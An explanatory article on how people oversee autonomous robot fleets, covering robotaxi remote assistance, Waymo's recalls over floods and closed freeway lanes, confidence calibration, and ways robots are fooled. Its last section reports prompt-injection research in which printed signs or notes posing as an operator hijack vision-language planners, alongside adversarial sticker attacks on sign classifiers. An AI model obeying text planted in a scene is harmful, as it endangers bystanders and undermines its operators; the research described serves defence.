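# Human oversight of autonomous robot fleets in unstructured real-world settings

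## Robot fleets and the people who supervise them

A robot fleet is a group of robots that one operator runs at the same time, with shared software and staff. Robotaxis are the best-known example, but driverless trucks, sidewalk delivery robots, warehouse picking arms, drones and tractors also work in fleets. The robots do most of the work without help. Human oversight includes watching them, responding when a robot cannot continue, sometimes taking the controls, and reviewing the records when something has gone wrong.

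*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines a fleet as a set of independent robots that run the same control policy, each in its own surroundings. (A control policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does.) Robots in a swarm, by contrast, coordinate with each other to reach a common goal. Both the independence and the shared policy matter for oversight. Other robots in a fleet can seldom free a stuck one, so a person usually has to help. And because the robots share a policy, if one makes a mistake in an unusual scene, the others will probably make the same mistake there.

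Oversight matters most in unstructured settings, which nobody has arranged for the robot and where people, objects and rules change without notice. In a factory cell, by contrast, engineers bolt a welding arm to the floor, fixtures hold each car door in the same position, and a fence keeps people out. Opening the gate typically stops the arm. Nobody can control a city street this way. A van may double-park, a road crew may put out cones that appear on no map, or a police officer may wave traffic through a red light.

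Engineers can choose where and when a robot works. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the vehicle-engineering standard usually cited as J3016, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system should function, such as places, weather, hours of the day and types of road. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. A narrow domain avoids many problems, but a street is still less predictable than a factory cell. Rain can start, or dirt can cover the lane lines, while the vehicle is driving. In the standard's example of a car that needs human help, the car has met unannounced roadworks inside its domain.

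### Who supervises the fleets today

Robotaxis supply most of the public evidence, and much of it comes from a single exchange of letters. In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026) answered for its driverless trucks, and Waymo, Zoox, Tesla, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro answered for their passenger services and test fleets. The companies were describing themselves to a critic with some power over them. All seven declined to disclose how often their vehicles get human help, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticized in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The letters are therefore decent evidence of what the supervisors' jobs involve, but they give little indication of how heavily the fleets rely on them.

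Robotaxi companies organise this work differently. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote agents who answer requests from the cars but do not continuously watch any of them; about 70 were on duty for some 3,000 cars in February 2026. A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing. Zoox wrote in its reply to Senator Edward J. Markey that its staff monitor the fleet but guide a car only when it sends a request. Tesla's operators wait on a queue of requests and connect to a car when internal software assigns it to them. Motional's cars typically still run with a person on board, according to Markey's office. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that people remotely drive the cars of the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide, but this is a commentator's claim and weaker evidence than a company's own account.

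Driverless trucks are supervised in a similar way. Aurora employs specialists in Texas and Pennsylvania who respond when a truck signals a problem such as an unusual road closure. They can offer information or advice but cannot steer or brake the truck. If nobody answers, the truck should make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

Sidewalk delivery robots on campuses and in cities also have remote operators. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), a study of where these operators look, describes their usual workplace as one screen showing several robots' camera feeds side by side. Some operators watch the feeds for long stretches, while others act only on alerts. The study adds that robot operators' interventions are often physical, such as clearing an obstacle or keeping a bystander from harm, which a remote operator cannot do.

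In warehouses, robots that pick goods out of bins call a remote person when they are at risk or cannot make progress. In 2022, Hoque and colleagues listed Amazon, Nimble and Plus One as companies whose robots temporarily hand over control to a remote operator. They also listed Waymo and Zoox, but both companies deny that their remote staff ever drive a car. Whether or not the list was right about them, the term "teleoperator" is used loosely for both people who operate a robot remotely and people who assist it without taking control.

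Drones normally fly under a remote pilot, who may steer by hand or watch a map while an autopilot follows the route. In a delivery or survey fleet, one pilot may supervise several aircraft. A farmer typically brings a driverless tractor to the field, starts it, and follows its progress on a phone or tablet. When the cameras detect a possible obstacle, the tractor stops and a person checks the images before it continues. Because the field is otherwise empty, the tractor can stand still for ten minutes without blocking anyone.

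### The forms of oversight

The closest form of supervision is the on-site operator, a person in or beside the robot who can take over or stop it at once. In a car, this is the safety driver, who feels the brakes and hears horns behind. An on-site operator needs no network connection to act, but each robot needs its own operator, an expense that fleet companies hope to get rid of.

In continuous remote monitoring, a person elsewhere watches live video or status data for trouble instead of waiting to answer a signal. SAE International illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can notice ringing without having monitored it. The difference matters because a robot sends no signal about an error it has not detected, so only someone who is already watching might catch it.

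In remote assistance, the robot asks for help, and a remote assistant answers a question, approves a plan or suggests a path while the robot keeps control of its own motion. In remote driving, a person elsewhere controls the motion directly. Many writers call remote driving "teleoperation", a word that SAE International avoids because the literature uses it inconsistently.

The last form of oversight is review after the event, when staff go through logs and recordings. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, records its remote agents' screens and opens tickets so that their actions can be reviewed. Tesla audits a selection of its remote sessions every week. According to its letter, Motional turns paths that a human has reviewed into training data for the whole fleet. Review comes too late to change the event itself, but a fix to shared software can reach every robot that would have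 made the same mistake.

Companies mix these forms. *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard from the British standards body BSI for slow vehicles on predefined routes, lists monitoring, assistance and driving as three functions of a single support system, and allows driving only under very limited conditions. People who write about fleets use "supervise" for all five forms, but J3016 uses it only for a driver who watches over a driver-assistance feature such as adaptive cruise control.

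### Remote assistance and remote driving in SAE J3016

J3016 defines levels of driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full, everywhere). At Levels 3 to 5, the hardware and software form an automated driving system (ADS), which can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" while engaged. This task consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination. At Level 3, a human must stay ready to take over. At Level 4, which includes driverless robotaxis and trucks, the ADS must be able to bring the vehicle to safety without anyone's help.

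Remote assistance and remote driving differ in who performs the driving task at that moment. SAE International defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of information or advice to a driverless vehicle in a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. For example, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, someone who is not at the in-vehicle controls performs part or all of the driving task in real time.

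Under J3016, distance has little to do with whether someone is a remote driver or a remote assistant. A woman who stands on the pavement and holds down a button on her key fob while her car parks itself is a remote driver, because she watches for hazards, such as a dog running out, and releases the button if one appears. An assistant a thousand miles away can draw a new path around a construction zone and remain an assistant, provided that the ADS does the watching and the steering.

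The companies base much of their safety argument on this distinction. A remote driver who sees the road late brakes late, whereas a late answer from a remote assistant in principle only makes the car wait longer, because the ADS is still watching the road and can refuse advice that no longer fits. This seems right about delays, but it can understate the influence of advice, since an assistant who isn't driving can still determine what the car does. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

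Some tools allow remote driving or come close to it. Tesla's staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps their speed at 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, and told the senator that nobody had used it outside training.

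A person who continuously watches a live feed with a finger on a stop button could be classed as an assistant or a driver, and the classification affects which legal duties they carry. In the British vocabulary, BSI (2023) explicitly counts monitoring the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" from beyond line of sight as remote driving, and excludes such interventions from remote assistance. J3016 supports the same classification less directly, since it lists monitoring the road as part of the driving task.

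The kind of support a fleet should have is partly an engineering choice. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) argues for starting with the operational design domain and the situations the vehicle will meet in it, then identifying which of those situations the automated driving system cannot handle alone.

Both kinds rely on the minimal risk condition, the stable state that a robot should reach when it cannot or should not continue. For a road vehicle, J3016 requires a stop, and at Levels 4 and 5 the ADS must be able to get there by itself. Depending on what has failed and where, the car may halt in its lane, pull out of traffic, or drive back to its depot. A stopped car can still pose a risk, since one that halts in a live lane is an obstacle to everyone behind it. A drone can stop in mid-air only briefly at best, so the equivalent state is normally a landing.

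SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) describes an automated driving system (ADS) that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition when it meets circumstances it cannot handle. The vehicle can request remote assistance, but only to resume the trip, so safety does not depend on the answer. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, accepted this reasoning in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. He said frequent calls might hurt a company's economics but are not in themselves a safety problem. He worried instead about the car that should have called and did not, because it was "driving confused without realizing it".

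### One blocked lane

A robotaxi arriving to pick someone up outside a hotel might find a delivery van stopped in its lane. The perception software detects a stationary vehicle and has to classify it as waiting in a queue or parked. The planning software finds no way past that it can take with enough confidence, so the car stops and sends a help request with camera images and a proposed plan. A remote assistant sees the van's driver unloading boxes and either approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to reach the outer lane. When the car is about to move, the automated driving system checks the road again and waits for a cyclist to pass before driving on.

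The sequence follows Motional's description of its own service. Cases like this, involving unusual static obstacles, made up about 90% of the company's remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now, according to its letter. Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so these shares show that the car got better at this kind of problem, but not how often it needs help overall.

The case went well because the software detected that it was stuck. If it had classified a cordoned-off street as open, it would not have sent a request, which is much of why fleets need supervisors and why supervisors who only answer calls may not be enough. How supervisors act also matters, since the assistant had a few camera views and perhaps a few seconds, and could have misread the van. If two hundred cars had been blocked at once, most would have had to wait. None of the company's remote tools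 could have removed a cone wedged under the bumper, and the losses from having nobody there to pull it out are a separate problem from the software's abilities. How much oversight is enough depends on how often each of these things happens, and the companies have not published most of those numbers.

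## How robots misread ordinary scenes

Motional's car at the hotel got help because its software could not find a way past the van. More dangerous errors occur when the software finds a route that no attentive driver would take. In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed with ordinary cones and signs.

### From sensor data to a plan

A driverless car typically carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Many times a second, software combines the readings from these sensors. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, marks out each object and gives it a label, such as "car", "pedestrian" or "traffic cone", and a confidence score. A tracking program then links the objects from one moment to the next and records their speed and direction. The car can keep an object's record for a while when something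 blocks the view.

A prediction program estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds. It might give a pedestrian at the kerb an 80% chance of waiting and a 20% chance of stepping out. The planner then generates paths for the car and gives each one a penalty, which rises with the risk of a collision, a broken traffic rule, hard braking or delay. The car follows the lowest-penalty path for a fraction of a second, and the cycle starts again. Some developers now train one large network to do several of these jobs. This makes it harder to find where an error began, but the errors are much the same.

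The simplest error occurs when a robot encounters an object that was missing from its training examples. A network with labels only for cars, people, cones and animals has none for a mattress that has fallen off a roof rack, so it either picks the nearest label or detects nothing. Lidar still measures a solid shape in the lane, and many systems avoid any solid shape whatever its label. But if the network labels the mattress as a car, the robotaxi's software may predict that it will drive away, and the vehicle will wait behind it.

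Industrial robots make this kind of error too. In November 2023, a robot arm at a produce centre in South Korea seized a technician who was inspecting it and crushed him to death against a conveyor belt. The Yonhap news agency reported that the arm, which moved boxes of peppers, had mistaken him for a box. A sensor that only has to detect whether a box is present can work for years without being able to distinguish a box from a person.

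In other cases, the robot labels an object correctly but misses its purpose in the scene. Thirty cones in a slanting line mark the edge of a closed lane, but software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle will find gaps wide enough for a car. Likewise, a police car in the next lane is usually just another vehicle, but sometimes its driver weaves across the freeway to hold back traffic.

The software can also identify an object and its meaning correctly but then apply the wrong rule. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Better cameras would not have helped, since the car had already detected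 the danger.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over the flooding fault. No car had to go to a garage, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and can change its software and maps remotely. While it worked on a permanent remedy, the company kept cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. In May Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather. The San Francisco news site SFist (2026) connected the suspension to cars that had driven into flooded areas, so the interim restrictions evidently did not prevent every such incident.

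An error can also develop while the car is standing still. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at the line when a police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled it to, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, citing the recall documents, reports that crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car. When the way ahead cleared, the car moved off without a new signal and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep an officer's instruction in force while the officer was out of view. The company completed an update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. An earlier fault led to similar behaviour around school buses. NHTSA's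 *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and set off again before its warning signals had ended.

### Why software can be confident and wrong

A robot sends a help request when an internal measurement crosses a limit. The confidence score for an important object may be too low, the camera and the lidar may disagree, or an object's label may keep changing. The planner may find no valid path, as it did behind the van, or the car may have stood still for too long. In an unflagged error, the car does the wrong thing while every measurement stays within its limits, so it sends no request.

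The confidence score is the measurement people are most tempted to trust, and it is easy to misread. A typical network first computes a raw score for each label. It then raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the results add up to 100%. If an object gets raw scores of 6 for "plastic bag", 2 for "rock" and 1 for "animal", "plastic bag" ends up with about 98%. This means only that "plastic bag" scored much higher than the other two labels. If the object is really a coil of wire and the network has no label for wire, the network still divides the full 100% among the three labels it has.

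A network is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the labels it assigns with 90% confidence should be correct. To measure calibration, engineers group a large set of test answers by confidence and calculate the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. If a network is right 82% of the time when its confidence is 90%, the gap for that group is 8 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

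Modern networks are often overconfident, partly because training keeps rewarding a higher probability for the correct label even after the network gets every training example right. The network can keep raising that probability by pushing its raw scores further apart. A common fix is to divide all the raw scores by the same number, chosen using test data. Dividing by two turns scores of 6, 2 and 1 into 3, 1 and 0.5, which lowers the confidence in "plastic bag" from 98% to about 82%. That wrong label still ranks first, so the fix helps only if 82% is low enough to trigger a request for human help.

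Good calibration on average can also hide very bad calibration in rare scenes. Suppose a network labels 10,000 road scenes "lane open", each with 99% confidence. Of these, 9,900 are ordinary, and the network labels 9,850 of them correctly. The other 100 show lanes that are closed in some unusual way or only look closed, and the network labels just 50 of them correctly, despite its 99% confidence. Its accuracy across all 10,000 scenes is still 99%, so an engineer who measured calibration on the whole set would find no fault.

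Inputs unlike the training data make this worse. A network that sorts scenes into two kinds effectively draws a boundary between them, and its confidence rises with distance from that boundary. In a simple case, a raw score of 2 gives 88% confidence, 4 gives 98%, and 8 gives 99.97%. A strange scene can fall far from the boundary, in a region with no training examples, and get a very high confidence score for that reason alone. The ordinary confidence score does not measure whether the training data included anything similar, which is what engineers want to know.

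Developers can add separate checks to catch misread scenes. A second program can measure how much a new scene differs from the training examples, or several networks can label the same scene and trigger an alarm if they disagree. A list of planned roadworks can warn the car about a closure that its cameras miss. Each check has limits, since networks trained on the same examples may all make the same mistake, and a list contains only the roadworks that somebody reported. Requiring the car to be more confident before it proceeds also catches more errors, but it stops more cars that had read the scene correctly.

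### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying riders on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Freeways normally have no pedestrians and few junctions, so in some ways they are simpler than streets. But a car travelling at 65 mph that first detects a line of cones from 150 metres away reaches them in about five seconds. That leaves very little time for a remote assistant to answer, and stopping in a live lane to wait is also hazardous.

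The first incursions were in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing the ramps and into construction zones that the road authority had planned. Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make the fleet more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. These dates and counts come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended in July.

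Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo with his fiancée that month, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance when the car sped up. SFist reported his claim that the car went through cones and swerved around trucks while police chased it. SFist also reported that a second video of his showed a remote operator taking over beforehand. That seems to conflict with Waymo's position that its remote staff never drive, but a rider's video can't establish what an operator did. The recall report contains nothing about a remote takeover.

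Waymo paused freeway rides in all four cities where it then offered them, including Miami, and recalled 3,871 vehicles. In the NHTSA report, Waymo said the cars might enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

These are two different faults. A car that fails to recognise the zone has made a perception error and drives as if the road were open. A car that gives too much weight to other hazards may have detected the cones correctly. Its planner rated the gap between the cones as a better option than staying near whatever else was on the road, perhaps a slow truck or a queue of braking cars. Waymo did not specify the other hazards or how many of the thirteen cars had which fault. In either case the planner rated its path as acceptable, so there was no obvious reason for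 the car to request help. The filing does not mention help requests from any of the thirteen.

Waymo addressed both faults with a software update that recognises construction zones better and ranks them higher among freeway hazards. The update also makes cars slow down whenever they detect that they may be in a construction zone. This is sensible because the cars no longer need a definite detection before slowing down. A slower car also gives a person more time to step in, and Waymo expanded what its remote assistants can do once a car is inside a zone. Freeway service began to return on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

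Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In one incident, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates this to 5 November. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo changed where the cars could drive on 6 November to keep them away from closed lanes, but three cars drove into a coned-off zone on 9 November. These could be the same three cars that entered the Burlingame closure, since KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places that incident in the later week.

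On 6 November, by Potter's dating, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a traffic break, in which California Highway Patrol officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The car tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it. Waymo has not published how the software classified the patrol cars. One plausible explanation is that it correctly identified them as slow vehicles and tried to overtake them, as a car normally would. There were no cones to recognise, so better detection of construction zones might not have helped.

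On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Waymo's permit, barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people and equipment were at work. He said the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May. The order stays in force until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Before deciding on a return, the DMV will review evidence, which must show that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Potter notes that the department gave no timetable.

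Waymo also took its driverless cars off freeways in its other markets, and kept testing with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. When Rivers wrote on 30 November, the only remedy was still to keep them off freeways.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports, and no one was hurt in any of the eleven closed-lane events that autumn. Judging the record requires knowing how many closed freeway lanes the cars met. If they met only a few hundred, the eight failures in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November are a terrible result. In May the company had told reporters that its cars safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate the fleet would have made about 370,000 passes in those 37 days, with one failure in some 46,000, but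 that figure covers every kind of construction zone, and most were presumably on city streets.

It is hard to judge whether the June remedy worked. The fleet had thirteen incursions on three days in spring and eleven events over about six weeks in autumn, but by autumn it was larger and served freeways in Austin. The software may have improved a lot and still not have been good enough. The DMV's argument seems stronger to me than Waymo's, because the error came back after repeated corrections and each new incursion put a car at speed near people on foot.

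### Rare scenes in a large fleet

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That is a little under 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a scene that a car meets once per million miles comes up about four times a week somewhere in the fleet, so the operator learns within days how its cars handle it. Most people would never meet that scene, since someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would do so about once in 83 years.

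Testing can easily miss a rare scene. If the scene occurs at random once per million miles on average, a million-mile test has a 37% chance of missing it. The developer needs about three million miles for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, and one encounter shows little about how the car handles variations of the scene. If the scene occurs once per hundred million miles, the same 95% chance requires about 300 million miles, more than the fleet's total driverless mileage up to June. Simulation helps mainly with scenes that engineers have thought of.

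Crash statistics can also miss these errors. Waymo's own figures, reported by El Español, are 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They are a serious argument that its cars are safer on average. But a car that wrongly drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds miles and no crash, so the error very slightly lowers the crash rate. To count such errors, a company has to look for them in recordings, complaints and police reports.

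A single rare scene can also confuse many cars. A freeway closure can last all night, and every car routed along that freeway meets the same cones while running the same software. Five cars made the error in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the Bay Area on 18 May. If someone had recognised what the first car was doing, they might have been able to route the others away. That would have depended on the time between cars, which the recall report doesn't give.

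## How simple tricks fool robots

The road crews whose cones Waymo's cars drove past weren't trying to mislead them, but someone who is trying can look for the input a robot handles worst and present it on purpose. Suppose a car passes 100 signs a day and its software misreads one in 10,000, or about one every hundred days. A person who finds a design that the software reliably misreads can put it up on the car's route and cause the error daily. The software's accuracy on ordinary signs is still 99.99%, so measuring that accuracy won't reveal the problem. If the fleet shares the same software, the design will probably fool every other car too, until the operator finds out about it.

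A robot will usually call for help if a trick makes it stop, but usually won't if the trick makes it carry on in error, as with the unflagged errors in the closed freeway lanes.

### Disguises

The US military research agency DARPA once trained a robot to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. Marines walked around in front of it for six days while its developers collected data. On the seventh day, the robot stood in the centre of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider, and eight Marines tried to touch it without being detected.

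All eight Marines evaded an AI security camera. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes Phil Root, a DARPA official, on the pair in the box, "You could hear them giggling the whole time." Root told the story to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who published it in his book *Four Battlegrounds*.

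The system had learned what walking people look like, so the Marines disguised their outline and gait. All eight Marines evaded it, but the system was a research prototype with very narrow training data, and the account is an anecdote without published measurements. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what such systems could do in 2023.

The trick probably matters less for a robotaxi, which may avoid a solid box in its lane however it classifies it, than for a machine that stops only when it detects a person. A robot arm in South Korea reportedly made a similar mistake when it mistook a technician for a box of peppers, although nobody was trying to deceive it.

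### Altered and fake road signs

In the best-known experiment on road signs, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, designed to make a neural network give it a wrong label they had chosen in advance (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). The network gave that label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

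The target was an academic classifier, a network that receives a picture of a sign and only has to name it. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a view of the whole street. Within months, Lu and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the stickers did not fool standard detectors. But *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled the sign reader of a commercial car in real driving.

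A broader test on commercial cars found that most such attacks failed. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published methods of hiding a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the software in four popular models from 2023 and 2024. Of 30 combinations of method, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two, both against stop-sign recognition in the same model, worked in all three attempts. The attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

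These were ordinary cars that display signs to a human driver, and the researchers drove them at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park, so the results provide little direct evidence about robotaxis. But they show that a trick's high success rate against an academic network is a poor guide to whether it will work on a manufacturer's own software.

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four models kept a sign in memory after detecting it. The researchers showed each car a sign for as little as one second, took it away and waited up to a minute. The sign stayed in the car's memory until the car drove past the spot.

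This memory makes real signs harder to hide and fake signs easier to plant. Say a car gets ten chances to detect a sign as it approaches. If an altered stop sign escapes detection with 80% probability each time, it has to escape all ten times, and the probability of that is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. Even if it works with just 20% probability each time, the probability of at least one success is about 89%. (The calculation treats the ten chances as independent. In practice, a sign that escapes detection at 30 metres will probably escape at 29 metres too, so hiding is somewhat easier than this.)

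Memory can't be the whole explanation for the failed attacks, though. The one model that kept no memory of stop signs resisted all six attacks on it, while the vulnerable model did have a memory. A more likely reason is that researchers had designed the attacks on openly available networks, and the patterns did not carry over to software the researchers had never seen.

The commercial tests covered only hidden signs, and the public evidence on whether fake signs fool robotaxis is informal. In 2024, Arizona content creator Jason Carr stopped Waymo cars by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024). Viewers objected that the cars might have stopped for a pedestrian about to step into the road. Carr then repeated the test from the sidewalk, and the car still stopped, according to Carscoops. CarExpert reports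 that it drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt, so the shirt is the more likely cause. The tests involved a commercial service on a public road, but a few videos aren't enough to estimate how often the trick works.

### Cones, people and other obstacles

In 2023 an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the hoods of empty Cruise and Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco. The group wanted to stop both companies from expanding their paid services, which California was about to rule on. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports dozens of cases over a few months. In the one it describes, the car's orange lights began flashing and it stayed where it was. The activists expected it to remain there until someone took the cone off.

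Mission Local reported that the group stopped a car from each company within 45 minutes one night that July. In the activists' experience, company staff could arrive to free a car in as little as ten minutes. Nobody has published how often the trick failed.

The companies never gave a full explanation. In the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise, Waymo pan TikTok of people disabling cars with cones*, Waymo's spokesperson said the group misunderstood how the cars work and called disabling them vandalism. Cruise's spokesperson said the cones had not affected its fleet "in a meaningful way overall". But Cruise had already told Fortune (2023) that its cars are designed to stop when they are unsure of the safest path. A cone on the hood could well trigger that response, because it stays directly in front of the car whichever way the car turns.

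The protest failed when the state utilities commission approved the expansion three to one, but people kept using the trick. In Denver, where Waymo began carrying riders in September 2026, police had linked one man to about 30 incidents by the end of November. He typically stopped his Toyota in front of a Waymo, surrounded the Waymo with cones and threw eggs at it, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*.

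At least one of those vehicles had a passenger inside, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. The district attorney's office saw no crime because the eggs had done no damage, although Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, wrote on 3 December that officials were still looking into it. The man repeated the trick 30 times against a local fleet of just over 100 vehicles, which shows how easily one person can reuse it.

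A person can stop a driverless car without any equipment by standing in the road. In 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic*, a passenger in San Francisco describes two men who blocked her car and asked for her phone number. The car stayed still and showed a message that help would come shortly.

The car correctly detected a man standing in front of it and stopped, as it should. Better recognition won't remove this weakness, because the men were exploiting the rule that protects pedestrians. A company could program its cars to edge forward when people block them, but the cars would then also edge towards people who had fallen or frozen in fright.

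### Printed text that a robot treats as an instruction

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and answers in text. Some robot developers use one as a planner because its general knowledge may help with scenes missing from the robot's own training data. For instance, it can read a handwritten "road closed" notice. But if somebody puts up a notice to mislead it, the model may treat the words as an instruction from its operator. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A simpler perception network that only labels objects can't make this mistake.

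Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, developed signs to hijack two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL. They tested the models on three image tasks: choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing, finding a particular police car from the air, and deciding what a car should do next. They then put printed signs in front of a small research vehicle whose path was blocked, so the right answer was to stop. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the researchers wanted, as a share of trials, first without a sign and then with one. The figures for the three image tasks come from images the researchers had not used to develop the signs.

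| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Search for a police car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving decision | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Research vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Research vehicle, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

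InternVL often gave the wrong answer with no sign in view, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points to its error rate in the driving task. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes than InternVL without a sign but far more with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading of text, which would mean that a more capable model can be easier to hijack this way.

They also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone acted on the model's answers. Without a sign, the drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When the debris-covered roof had a sign declaring it safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs.

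On the research vehicle, GPT-4o mentioned the obstacle and the danger of a collision in its written explanation, then gave the sign as the reason to move forward. The model had detected the danger, much as Waymo's software detected the flooded road, and the error came in deciding how to respond.

Ordinary notes can work too. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note, then asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort the items. Across 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note as a control, the misleading notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers scored only the written plans and did not run them on a robot arm.

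The averages hide large differences between notes. Notes that looked like plain labels never worked. Notes written as if they came from an operator, a control system or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the wording of the real command. Giving the model a full sorting rule made the notes succeed more often, apparently because a note could then be worded as a replacement for the rule.

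In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation referred to the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models read the text and deferred to it. They attribute the low success rate of attacks on Qwen mainly to its inattention to text in the scene. If so, a more conspicuous note might work more often. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, since by their count Qwen explicitly rejected the note in about a fifth of the failed attacks.

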